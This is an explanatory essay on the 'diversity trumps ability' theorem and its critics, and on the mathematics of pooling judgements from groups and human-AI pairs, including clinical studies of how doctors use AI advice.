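The original statement of the theorem allowed two solutions to be equally good. In Thompson's counterexample, the solutions a, b, c and d are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver moves from b to c and another moves from c to b. Some solver can always move on, as the theorem requires, but no solver ever gets from b or c to d. The best solver goes straight from a to d, and the other two add nothing to its result. The theorem holds if every solution has a different value (a one-to-one value function), because every move is then an improvement.

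Even the corrected theorem depends on having many identical copies of the best solver. Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws select a random team of fifty, which almost certainly includes all six solvers. Another 10,000 throws produce a pool in which the best solver almost certainly appears at least fifty times, so the fifty best members of the pool are all copies of that solver. Because the theorem assumes that fifty copies achieve no more than one, it in effect compares a team of all the solvers with a single solver. Thompson objects that people don't behave like this. Ten people painting a house probably wouldn't all paint the same wall, the way ten copies of one algorithm would.

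Neither the simplified, finite version of Hong and Page's theorem nor the more general one proves that able people think alike. Hong and Page called the identical copies an artefact of the finite version, and said that in the general version the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical. Romaniega replies that the general version gets this result by assuming that the best solvers cluster together.

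Without the clones, there is little left to prove. The assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always reach the best solution, since somebody can improve on any other solution. They also guarantee that the best solver sometimes fails alone. The whole group therefore does better than the best solver, and Thompson argues that the theorem amounts to little more than this. A theorem with a short proof can still be useful, but this one assumes that somebody on the team will be able to help when the others get stuck, which is what an employer would want to find out.

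Romaniega adds that the same assumptions imply much more than Hong and Page claimed. A large enough random team would always find the best solution, and its members would always agree on it. If real teams don't behave this way, at least one of the assumptions doesn't hold for them.

Thompson also points out that the theorem doesn't apply to the simulation. Thompson's own version used steps of up to 20 places, so no solver can leave the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest is within the next 20 places, which has a chance of only about 1%. Otherwise all solvers get stuck at that point, which the theorem assumes can't happen. Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation doesn't meet this condition, but treat it as the main evidence.

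Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. Computer scientists have long known that making some choices at random can improve an algorithm, and Thompson argued that the random teams had benefited from randomness rather than diversity. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse teams should do even better, so Thompson built several teams of ten that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, which counts the positions in which two solvers' lists of steps differ. All of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson also objected to calling this measure "diversity", since one could just as well call it "hostility" and recommend teams whose members dislike one another.

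### Replies to Thompson

The argument about randomness is the weakest part of the critique, because Hong and Page's measure of diversity is poor. It treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. The ten lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) would form a maximally diverse team, yet they contain only ten of the twenty available steps. Ten random solvers have about sixteen different steps between them.

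Grim and colleagues measured diversity by how many different steps a team has. Teams they built to cover as many steps as possible significantly outperformed random ones. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, argues in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that some ways of measuring diversity pick out teams that reliably beat random teams. Random selection works well in the simulation because it usually produces a varied set of steps.

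The defenders have a weaker case on the missing condition. In a letter published in 2015, Page replied that Thompson's counterexample violates a condition in the 2007 book *The Difference*, which according to Page requires that some solvers can always find a better solution. Grim and colleagues agree that the book had already dealt with the problem. Romaniega disagrees, because the condition printed in the book requires only that no solution except the best leaves every solver stuck. On Romaniega's reading, a solver could satisfy it by moving to an equally good solution.

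The economist Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule repairs the theorem. He pointed out that shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still choose one. Romaniega answers that a rule for choosing between b and c doesn't help anybody find d. But Kuehn's repair does work if the rule gives b and c a fixed ranking. If c counts as slightly better than b, the solver who moves from c to b makes the solution worse. The theorem forbids this, so the counterexample no longer applies. Fixing the ranking is the same as adding the condition that Thompson said was missing. The mistake is therefore easy to correct, but correcting it doesn't answer the objection that the theorem mostly restates its assumptions.

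### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega also proves a theorem in the same style with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. It doesn't need clones, and it allows members to disagree. If one member changes the solution and the next changes it back, the search ends.

In Romaniega's ability team, no member makes a solution worse. There may be solutions from which every member knows how to reach the best one, and from each of the others exactly one member can make progress. In the diverse team, the members can between them get from almost any solution to every better one, but one member makes a single mistake, moving from one solution to a worse one.

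In the example with solutions a to d, this mistake could be a move from c back to b. If a colleague has just moved the solution from b to c, the two disagree and the team ends up with b. The ability team always reaches d, so it does better on average.

Romaniega's point is that a few changes to the assumptions, none less plausible than the originals, reverse the conclusion. Romaniega doesn't claim that this theorem describes real teams. This is a good reply to Page, who described the original theorem in *The Difference* as "a mathematical truth" and not a metaphor, because the original theorem is true only of teams that meet its conditions.

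However, the counter-theorem depends just as heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the ability team always finds the best solution, so the diverse team loses even if its one mistake almost never matters. The ability team succeeds partly because some member can improve on any solution short of the best, which is what Hong and Page meant by diversity. It would fail if all its members got stuck on the same inferior solution.

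Romaniega concludes that the original theorem needs "a more 'able' problem solver" who can make progress where others can't, not diversity. But in the four-solution example, Y makes progress where X can't, despite being less able than X overall and better only at b. Y, unlike Z, has skills that complement X's, whether one calls this ability or diversity.

### When ability carries over to new problems

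Other critics accept the simulation but doubt that its best solvers are experts. Because the values on each ring are random, a solver's score on one ring doesn't predict its score on another. On one ring that Grim and colleagues examined, all nine of the best solvers had steps 4 and 12, but none of the best solvers on the next ring had either step. Grim and colleagues say these solvers are better described as the luckiest.

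An expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. Holman and colleagues cite a study in which a researcher served judges at a California wine competition the same wine several times. Each judge's scores for it typically varied by about 4 points on a 20-point scale, which suggests that the scores partly reflected chance.

Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother so that ability could carry over. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight lines, so that nearby solutions had similar values. With a smoothing factor of 5, the points with random values are five places apart on average. Many real problems are smooth in this way. For example, a slightly different dose of a drug usually has only a slightly different effect.

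Random teams did better when the smoothing factor was below 4, and teams of the best performers did better when it was above 4. Their advantage was small but consistent. With a factor of 6, teams of the best performers averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.756 for random teams.

A solver's score on one smooth ring also helped predict its score on another. At a smoothing factor of 5, 99.5% of the best solvers had step 1, and the same share had step 12. Step 1 can climb any slope, and step 12 can jump across a valley to higher ground. These advantages are the same on every smooth ring, so it makes more sense to call solvers with these steps experts.

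Even on smooth rings, random teams outperform experts again if solvers can have longer steps, because there are then more useful steps that the best solvers lack. With a smoothing factor of 8, this happens once steps can be as long as 24. As a rough rule, random teams do better when the longest allowed step is at least three times the smoothing factor.

The results also depend on how the team works together. In what Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search from the same point at once, and the best solution any of them finds becomes everyone's next starting point. Hong and Page had reported that their results didn't seem to depend on whether teams used a relay or a tournament, but Grim and colleagues found that the tournament strongly favoured random teams when steps longer than 10 were available.

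Small teams do better with the best solvers than with randomly chosen ones, while the reverse is true of large teams. Teams that mix the two often do better than teams of only one kind, which suggests that choosing only for ability or only for diversity is often a mistake.

Several other models and experiments concern how members should share what they find:

- Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, used simulations and experiments to compare people who build on one another's solutions in turn with people who work separately and then select the best result. Which method did better depended on the problem's complexity and on an aspect of the solvers' skill.
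- In a simulation by Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, groups whose members each followed a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always followed the best one available.
- Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found in simulations that it helped to mix people of different abilities. When people differed in knowledge, it was better in the long run to keep similar people together, because this preserved more variety in the network as a whole.

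These findings are a reason to doubt that a team of varied people will do well however it is organised.

### A task in which ability means something

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also argue that Hong and Page's random ring has no structure for an expert to exploit. They found that nearly half of the random teams of ten had all twelve possible steps between them. Such a team can search everything within reach, so it would beat a team with fewer steps even if those steps suited the problem very well.

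In an earlier paper, *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski changed the task by adding a "stairway", a series of points with steadily rising values, to the random ring. A solver can climb the stairway only with the right steps, such as 5 and 12. The problem becomes more complex as the number of different steps required increases. In this version, a solver's ability comes from having steps that suit the task.

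When the stairway required three different steps, small teams of the best solvers outperformed small random teams. Their lead shrank as the teams grew, and disappeared in teams of more than ten. Reijula and Kuorikoski suggest that the lead shrank because additional members of the best team mostly duplicated steps it already had, while the random team came closer to having all of them.

The best solvers did better than random teams when the team was small and the stairway needed few different steps. Random teams did slightly better when the team was large and the stairway needed many different steps. This makes sense, because a solver with three steps can't climb a stairway that needs six, however good those three steps are. Using a different model, Reijula (2016) had similarly found in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that diversity helped only if the problems were difficult enough.

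Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested the claim in a model that Hong and Page published in 2001. A solution in this model is a series of yes-or-no decisions, and each solver can reverse a few particular sets of them. When the starting points and the order of the solvers' moves were random, neither random teams nor teams of the best solvers did systematically better.

This is only weak evidence against Hong and Page, because the model represents both ability and diversity badly. Its values are random, so there is again no pattern for an expert to exploit. Reversing the same decisions twice restores the original solution, so a solver with four moves can reach only 16 of the more than a million solutions that twenty decisions allow.

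The 2001 model is more useful for studying how much each new member adds. Hong and Page proved that a new solver can contribute more than the previous one did, which economists would not normally expect of additional workers. In Reijula and Kuorikoski's simulation, this happened in 23% of cases for teams of three and 12% for teams of eight. On average, each new member added less than the one before.

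### From the model to real teams

Hong and Page's simulation does establish that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, illustrates this with basketball. Kobe Bryant was the best player in the NBA in 2003, but Mayo-Wilson guesses that five Kobe Bryants would have lost to a random selection of NBA players, because the random team would have passed the ball and included someone who defended. A relay coach, by contrast, should just choose the fastest runners. Hong and Page's result shows that a team can be like the basketball team even when nobody specialises and every member works on the whole problem.

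The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and some of the advice people have drawn from it goes much too far. In *The Difference*, Page recommends that a firm choosing two hundred employees from thousands of smart applicants should "seek out difference" and not necessarily rank them by a crude ability score. The theorem can't support this advice, because it compares a team that includes everyone needed with copies of a single solver. As Romaniega points out, it doesn't compare the twenty top-scoring applicants on a test with twenty chosen at random, although Hong and Page presented it as relevant to that choice.

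The simulation comes closer to the employer's situation, but it measures ability on the same problem that the team has to solve, whereas an employer usually has to test applicants on other problems. Such a test would be useless if the work resembled a random ring, because success on one problem wouldn't predict success on the next. The test would be informative if the ring were smoother, but then the highest scorers might also make the better team.

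The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to argue for democracy. She argued that including everyone is the easiest way to make a group cognitively diverse, and that diversity matters more than individual ability. Landemore also relies on Page's diversity prediction theorem, which is about averaging estimates, not joint search. According to Grim and colleagues, Kuehn believes that Thompson's criticisms do little damage to political theorists' use of the result.

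But the theorem requires everyone to value solutions in the same way, and people disagree in politics partly because they want different things. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that even scientists with the same evidence may disagree about how good an approach is. Romaniega also notes that the theorem implies unanimous agreement, and Landemore accepts that deliberation rarely produces it. The theorem is not a good argument for including everyone, though there may be others.

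Other writers have cited the result as evidence that recruiting more women or members of underrepresented groups would improve science. Grim and colleagues reply that the result doesn't support this, just as their own results on smooth rings don't show that diversity would harm science. The solvers in the model differ only in their steps, so the model provides no evidence about how demographic differences relate to differences in method.

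The model also leaves out most of what makes real teams difficult. Its solvers always recognise a better solution, never make a solution worse, and spend no time explaining their ideas to one another. Mayo-Wilson observes that adding people can worsen a team's results in reality but not in these models. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether diversity beats ability, and they have done so with both people and language models.

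Applying the model to a particular team would also require information that managers rarely have. Mayo-Wilson compares them to someone recruiting explorers for the American West before Europeans had mapped it. If the terrain is rugged, the expedition needs climbers, hunters and botanists, but the expedition is partly meant to find out how rugged the terrain is.

A manager may also not know how varied the candidates' methods are. The simulation draws its random teams from all 1,320 possible solvers, but people with the same training often use similar methods, so a team chosen at random from a single profession may have little cognitive diversity. A manager who wants more has to look for people with different methods.

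## The theory of combining judgements

The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model always recognise a better solution when a colleague finds one. But often nobody can check an answer at the time, as when three radiologists disagree about a scan, so the team has to rely on a rule for combining its members' judgements. The mathematics is simplest when the members each estimate a number and the team averages the estimates.

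### Averaging estimates

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. They guess 40, 56 and 66, which average 54. The low guess partly cancels the two high ones, and the diversity prediction theorem, another result that Hong and Page put forward, gives the exact amount:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, and here it measures the group's diversity. The three people's squared errors are 100, 36 and 256, which average 130.67. Their guesses lie 14 below, 2 above and 12 above the mean, so the variance is (196 + 4 + 144)/3 = 114.67. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 16, which is the squared error of the mean guess, 54.

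To prove the theorem, write c for the average guess and t for the truth, and split each member's error into two parts:

guess − t = (guess − c) + (c − t).

Squaring both sides gives

(guess − t)² = (guess − c)² + 2(guess − c)(c − t) + (c − t)².

Averaging this over all the members removes the middle term, because distances from the mean (here −14, 2 and 12) always add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

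Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error, however bad the guesses are. The average can still be less accurate than the best guess, though. In this example, the average of 54 beats the best guess of 56. If the third person had guessed 90 instead of 66, the average would have been 62, and the team would have done better to use the guess of 56 alone.

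### When more diversity raises the error

Adding diversity can increase the error of the average, because the theorem's two terms, the variance and the average squared error, depend on the same guesses, and changing one usually changes the other. Changing the third guess from 66 to 90 raises the variance from 114.67 to 434.67, but it raises the average squared error by more, from 130.67 to 578.67, so the squared error of the average rises from 16 to 144. Romaniega gives an example in which the variance more than triples and the squared error of the average becomes over forty times larger.

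Romaniega accuses Page of making this mistake in a lecture that blamed the "madness of crowds" on like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd with widely scattered guesses can be just as wrong if its average error is large enough to offset the scatter. Page was more careful in *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against simply choosing the most diverse group, because such a group's average error must be even higher than its diversity.

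Romaniega also wrongly claims that an increase in diversity never lowers the average squared error. Suppose the true value is 50, and two people who both guessed 60 change their guesses to 45 and 55. The variance rises from 0 to 25, while the average squared error falls from 100 to 25. But the variance can't exceed the average squared error, so a large enough increase in diversity does force that error up.

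Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved the same identity in 1994 for ensembles, which are sets of machine-learning models that make a prediction together. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite it as the reason why all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared errors and plain averages. They derive similar formulas for several other measures of error, all of the form

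expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over many training samples, and variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next. Diversity is the disagreement among the ensemble's members. When answers are simply right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer, because dissent is useful only when the majority is wrong. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should balance diversity against bias and variance rather than maximise it.

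Correlated errors also limit how much a team gains by growing. Suppose that all members are equally accurate, with no tendency to guess too high or too low, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The expected squared error of the average of n guesses is then r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single guess. Averaging ten guesses cuts the expected squared error to 10% if the errors are independent, but only to 55% if r is 0.5. At that correlation, no team can get below 50%, the level that two members with independent errors reach.

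### Votes and correlated errors

Members have to vote on questions with a yes-or-no answer. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result, the jury theorem, in 1785. If the members vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With members who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101. If the members are right less than half the time, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member.

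The theorem assumes that votes are independent, which is unlikely when colleagues trained together and look at the same scan. Three radiologists who are each right on 80% of scans reach 89.6% by majority vote if their errors are independent. If they instead notice the same features and give the same answer on half of the scans, and judge the other half independently, the majority is right on 84.8% of scans, assuming each radiologist is still right 80% of the time on both halves. Adding a hundred radiologists with the same habits could not raise this above 90%, because they would all still give the same answer on half of the scans, and that answer would be wrong 20% of the time.

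Voting can make a team less accurate than each of its members. Suppose A and B are both wrong on 10% of the scans, A and C on another 10%, and B and C on a further 10%. Each radiologist is still right on 80%, but the majority is wrong on 30%. The correlation between any two radiologists' errors is 0.375, lower than the 0.5 in the previous example, where voting helped. If no two radiologists were ever wrong on the same scan, the majority would always be right. A team of three who are each right on 80% of scans can therefore be right on anywhere between 70% and 100%, and the correlation between each pair doesn't determine where in that range the team falls.

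Giving everyone an equal vote also wastes expertise. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert. If the weaker members can only vote, the team would do better to follow the expert alone. They may still help if they can say how sure they are.

### Pooling two judges of unequal ability

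Signal-detection theory, which deals with telling a signal from noise, provides a formula for combining judgements. When two radiologists read a scan, the theory treats each one's impression of how suspicious it looks as a number. A radiologist's sensitivity is the difference between their average impression of scans with a tumour and their average impression of scans without one, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If half of the scans show a tumour, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 2 is right 84% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 1 is right 69% of the time.

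Call the better judge's sensitivity d1, the other's d2, and the correlation between their noise r. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best possible way of pooling their impressions gives

pooled sensitivity² = d1² + (d2 − r × d1)² / (1 − r²).

The formula comes from separating what is new in the second judge's impression from what it shares with the first. Subtracting r times the first impression from the second leaves a remainder whose noise is unrelated to the first judge's noise and has a variance of 1 − r². On average, this remainder differs by d2 − r × d1 between scans with and without a tumour. The squared sensitivities of unrelated sources add up, so the second judge adds (d2 − r × d1)² / (1 − r²) to the pair's squared sensitivity.

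The table applies the formula to a judge with a sensitivity of 2, who would be right on 84.1% of scans alone.

| Partner's sensitivity | Noise correlation | Pooled sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 87.6% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.05 | 84.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 86.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.24 | 86.8% |

Two equally good judges gain from pooling their judgements whenever the correlation between their errors, r, is below 1, though the gain is small when r is high. A weaker partner can also help, and adds nothing only when r equals d2/d1, the ratio of the weaker judge's sensitivity to the better judge's. The weaker judge's impression is then the better judge's impression with extra noise.

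Surprisingly, the weaker partner becomes useful again in the last row, as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.8, the partner's impression consists mostly of noise that also affects the better judge, so it indicates how far that noise has misled them both. The best rule is to subtract part of the partner's impression from the better judge's, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract the sound of an engine. A team of doctors would be unlikely to treat a colleague's opinion this way.

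The added term is a square, so ideal pooling never does worse than the better judge alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a person who makes perfect use of an AI system's advice. In its model, the advice never hurts, but it helps less when it overlaps more with what the person already knows or when the person is more expert.

Real judges can do worse, for instance if they treat overlapping information as independent, which economists call correlation neglect. If the noise were independent, the best rule for judges with sensitivities of 2 and 1 would give the first judge's impression twice the weight of the second's. If they use this rule when the correlation is 0.5, their pooled sensitivity is 1.89, and they are right on 82.8% of scans, compared with 84.1% for the better judge alone. In an experiment reported in *What failure in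 collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, some pairs of people with very unequal sensitivities did worse than their better member.

Not knowing the correlation is also a problem. In the same example, the team should add the weaker judge's impression if r is below 0.5 and subtract it if r is above 0.5. If they know only that r lies between 0.3 and 0.7, any fixed weight other than zero might do harm. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines this problem for a person with an AI adviser. Any new information is useful if the person knows how the AI's errors relate to their own. Otherwise, they can count on a gain only under much narrower conditions, such as negatively correlated errors. A gain is still possible when the errors are positively correlated, but the person can safely use less of the AI's advice.

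### A person and an AI system

People and AI systems may work well together because they make different mistakes. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace this difference to two sources. One party may have information that the other lacks, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient and the AI has only the scan. The parties may also process the same information differently. People can learn a task from a few examples, while an AI system may detect variations in the data that are too small for a person to notice.

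In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how closely people and AI systems agree. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs of animals and objects to four different degrees. Then 145 people and five image-recognition systems sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the systems gave a probability for every category. A statistical model combined the answers of two judges at a time and estimated the correlation between them. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a system, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two systems.

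Their formula for a pair's accuracy contains the same expression as the two-judge formula. By that formula, a partner with 80% of a person's sensitivity and a correlation of 0.4 adds slightly more than an equally sensitive partner with a correlation of 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues found that adding a less accurate machine to one person could be better than adding a second person, provided the machine was not much less accurate. AlexNet, whose accuracy was low, was not always a better partner than a second person.

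Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is different from synergy. In their study, a statistical model did all the combining, whereas in a clinic a doctor usually sees the AI's answer and has to decide whether to accept it.

How well the doctor must do this depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose a person is right on 80% of scans and an AI system on 85%, and their answers are distributed as follows.

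| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70% | 10% |
| Person wrong | 15% | 5% |

The person and the AI disagree on 25% of the scans. If they keep every answer they agree on, they get 70% of the scans right, plus whatever disagreements they resolve correctly. To beat the AI's 85%, they have to choose the right answer in more than 15 out of every 25 disagreements, or 60%. Settling disagreements by coin toss would get them 82.5% on average, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

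Now suppose the AI improves to 95% and the person stays at 80%.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 78% | 2% |
| Person wrong | 17% | 3% |

The pair must now side with the right party in more than 17 out of every 19 disagreements, or about 89%. Even if it resolves every disagreement correctly, it reaches only 97%.

The better AI makes augmentation easier, however. With the weaker AI, the pair beats the person alone if it resolves more than 40% of disagreements correctly, and with the stronger one it needs only about 11%. An AI system can therefore greatly help the people who use it and still do better without them, which fits the average gains and losses that Vaccaro and colleagues measured. The thresholds also depend on how much the person's and the AI's errors overlap. If the person were right on every scan that the 95% AI got wrong, the pair would need to resolve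 only 80% of disagreements correctly to match the AI alone, and could in principle reach 100% accuracy.

Hemmer and colleagues distinguish the improvement a pair could make from the improvement it does make. With the 85% AI, a pair that resolved every disagreement correctly would reach 95% accuracy, ten points more than the AI alone. A pair that resolves 70% of them correctly reaches 87.5%, achieving a quarter of the possible gain.

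In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) takes this upper limit as the standard to beat, comparing the pair on each case with whichever party was closer to the truth. A rule that always picks one of the two answers can't beat this standard, however well it picks. The standard is too strict a test of whether a pair is worth having, because a pair that was right on 94% of scans would fail it despite outperforming the AI by nine percentage points.

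The average of two estimates of a number can beat Ferrario's standard. If the truth is 50, the average of 40 and 56 is 48, which is closer than either guess. For yes-or-no questions, Ferrario proves that a compromise between the two parties' probabilities can't beat the standard under many common measures of error, so the pair has to be able to become more confident than either party. This can be reasonable. If half of all scans show a tumour, and two people with independent evidence each think that a particular scan is 80% likely to show one, the correct combined probability is about 94%.

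### Why no simple rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that settling disagreements by following whoever is more confident can backfire, even if every party is calibrated. Calibration means that, for example, exactly 90% of the cases to which a party gives a probability of 90% turn out positive.

The following example has fifteen scans.

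| Number of scans | Person's probability of a tumour | AI's probability of a tumour | Scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives ten scans a 90% probability of showing a tumour, and nine of them do. Each gives the other five a 40% probability, and two of them do. If each reports a tumour whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right on twelve of the fifteen scans. But if they follow the more confident party when they disagree, they are right on only eleven. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

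The theorem extends this to every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, there is some set of cases on which it does worse than the least accurate party. To prove this, Peng and colleagues observe that a rule that doesn't always follow a given party must contradict it for some combination of probabilities. For each party, they construct cases in which that party is right whenever this combination occurs. They then join all the cases into one set, on which the rule is less accurate than every party.

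The one exception is a calibrated party that is completely certain, because it is then always right. One party could therefore make all the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure isn't enough. In the example, the person's 90% confidence matches their accuracy on average, but they are wrong on the scan where the AI disagrees.

According to Peng and colleagues, successful ways of combining judgements either rely on independent errors, as the jury theorem does, or learn from past cases how the parties' judgements relate. They recommend learning, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI will make independent errors. Someone who had learned from earlier cases that disagreements usually mean there is no tumour would get thirteen of the fifteen scans right.

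The theorem concerns the worst case, and doesn't imply that following the more confident party usually fails. Confidence was very useful in the photograph study. On the most distorted pictures, the statistical model combined a person's and a machine's answers correctly 63.6% of the time when it ignored how confident each was and which categories each tended to confuse. Adding this information raised the figure to 74.8%, and the machine's confidence contributed the most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, people using it were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone.

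### Conditions for synergy and seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, look for the exact conditions under which a pair achieves synergy on yes-or-no questions. They define two of them:

- Human Correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
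- Algorithmic Correction means that when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

If the pair keeps every answer that the person and the AI agree on, these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. The pair beats the AI if, when the two disagree, it sides with the person rightly more often than wrongly. The same reasoning applies to beating the person. When the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

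This restates the bar in the example with the AI that is right 85% of the time. Suppose that out of every 100 scans, the pair sides with the person against the AI on 13, correctly on 8 and wrongly on 5. The pair is then right on 88 scans, three more than the AI, and has resolved 18 of the 25 disagreements correctly.

If the final decision sometimes differs from an answer that the person and the AI both gave, the pair may get some cases wrong that both had right, or some right that both had wrong. The pair achieves synergy if its net gain from siding with the person and its net gain from siding with the AI each exceed its net loss from these departures.

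These conditions nearly restate the definition of synergy, so they don't help much in predicting which pairs will achieve it. But a hospital can use them to decide what to count. They also show why it can be inadequate to design AI advice so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice more often than not, which is a common goal. In 1,000 scans, the 95% AI is right and the person wrong 170 times, and the AI is wrong and the person right 20 times. A doctor who accepts 90 of the 170 good answers and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones meets that goal but is right on only 88.5% of scans, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

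Campagner and colleagues let the final decision use anything known about the case, not just the two answers. They think this is necessary because they read Peng and colleagues as having proved that synergy is generally impossible with simpler rules, but the theorem shows only that such rules cannot guarantee synergy.

Campagner and colleagues then examined data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was a real system in the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, and a simulated one in the rest. In the table, an override is a final decision that keeps the clinician's first diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

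| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
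| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone in all seven studies, but achieved synergy in only three. In those three, clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. The largest gain, of nine points, came from a small study in which seven orthopaedists examined twelve X-ray images.

In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the people, and fewer than half of the overrides were right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to make less effort to correct it, so nobody catches its mistakes.

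Their counts don't support this explanation very well. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% in the colorectal study, which achieved synergy. The clinicians in the four studies caught many of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they kept their own answer in 59% to 84% of cases, compared with 23% in the colorectal study and 19% in the X-ray study. Clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study also kept their wrong answers often, in 66% of such cases, but this did less harm because they were more accurate than the AI.

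The rising bar in the two disagreement tables explains the pattern more simply, because a more accurate AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule it wrongly. A strong AI may still make people less vigilant, but researchers would have to vary its accuracy on the same task to find out. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may also have made these clinicians less willing to change it.

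### Sending each case to the better judge

A person and an AI can avoid settling disagreements by deciding in advance who should handle each case. In this arrangement, called deferral, a system sends some cases to the person and leaves the rest to the AI. David Madras and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2018, which they called learning to defer. Its designers need past cases with the person's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. The system learns from these to predict which of the two is more likely to be right on a new case.

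For example, suppose that 60% of scans are routine and 40% are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the routine scans and 70% of the unusual ones, which is 85% overall. The person is right on 80% of both kinds. If the AI handles the routine scans and the person handles the unusual ones, they are right on 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% of all scans. That is four percentage points better than the AI alone, and the person has to look at only 40% of the scans.

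Kate Donahue and colleagues established in 2022 that this works only if each party is better at some recognisable kind of case. If the AI improves to 90% on unusual scans, it is better at both kinds and the system should never defer. The system must also tell the kinds apart before anyone knows the answer. As the fifteen scans illustrate, it may not be clear from the parties' own probabilities who has the advantage, so the designers need past outcomes.

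Sending a case to one party also means giving up the other's opinion. In the example of the 80% person and the 85% AI, a pair could reach 95% by resolving every disagreement correctly, while deferral reaches 89% if the system can recognise only whether a scan is routine. Peng and colleagues describe a method that Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed in 2024 to keep some of the benefit of both opinions. Alur and colleagues look for groups of cases that one party can't tell apart and check whether the other party's judgement adds anything within each group. For instance, two patients may have identical records, but a doctor may see that one looks much sicker.

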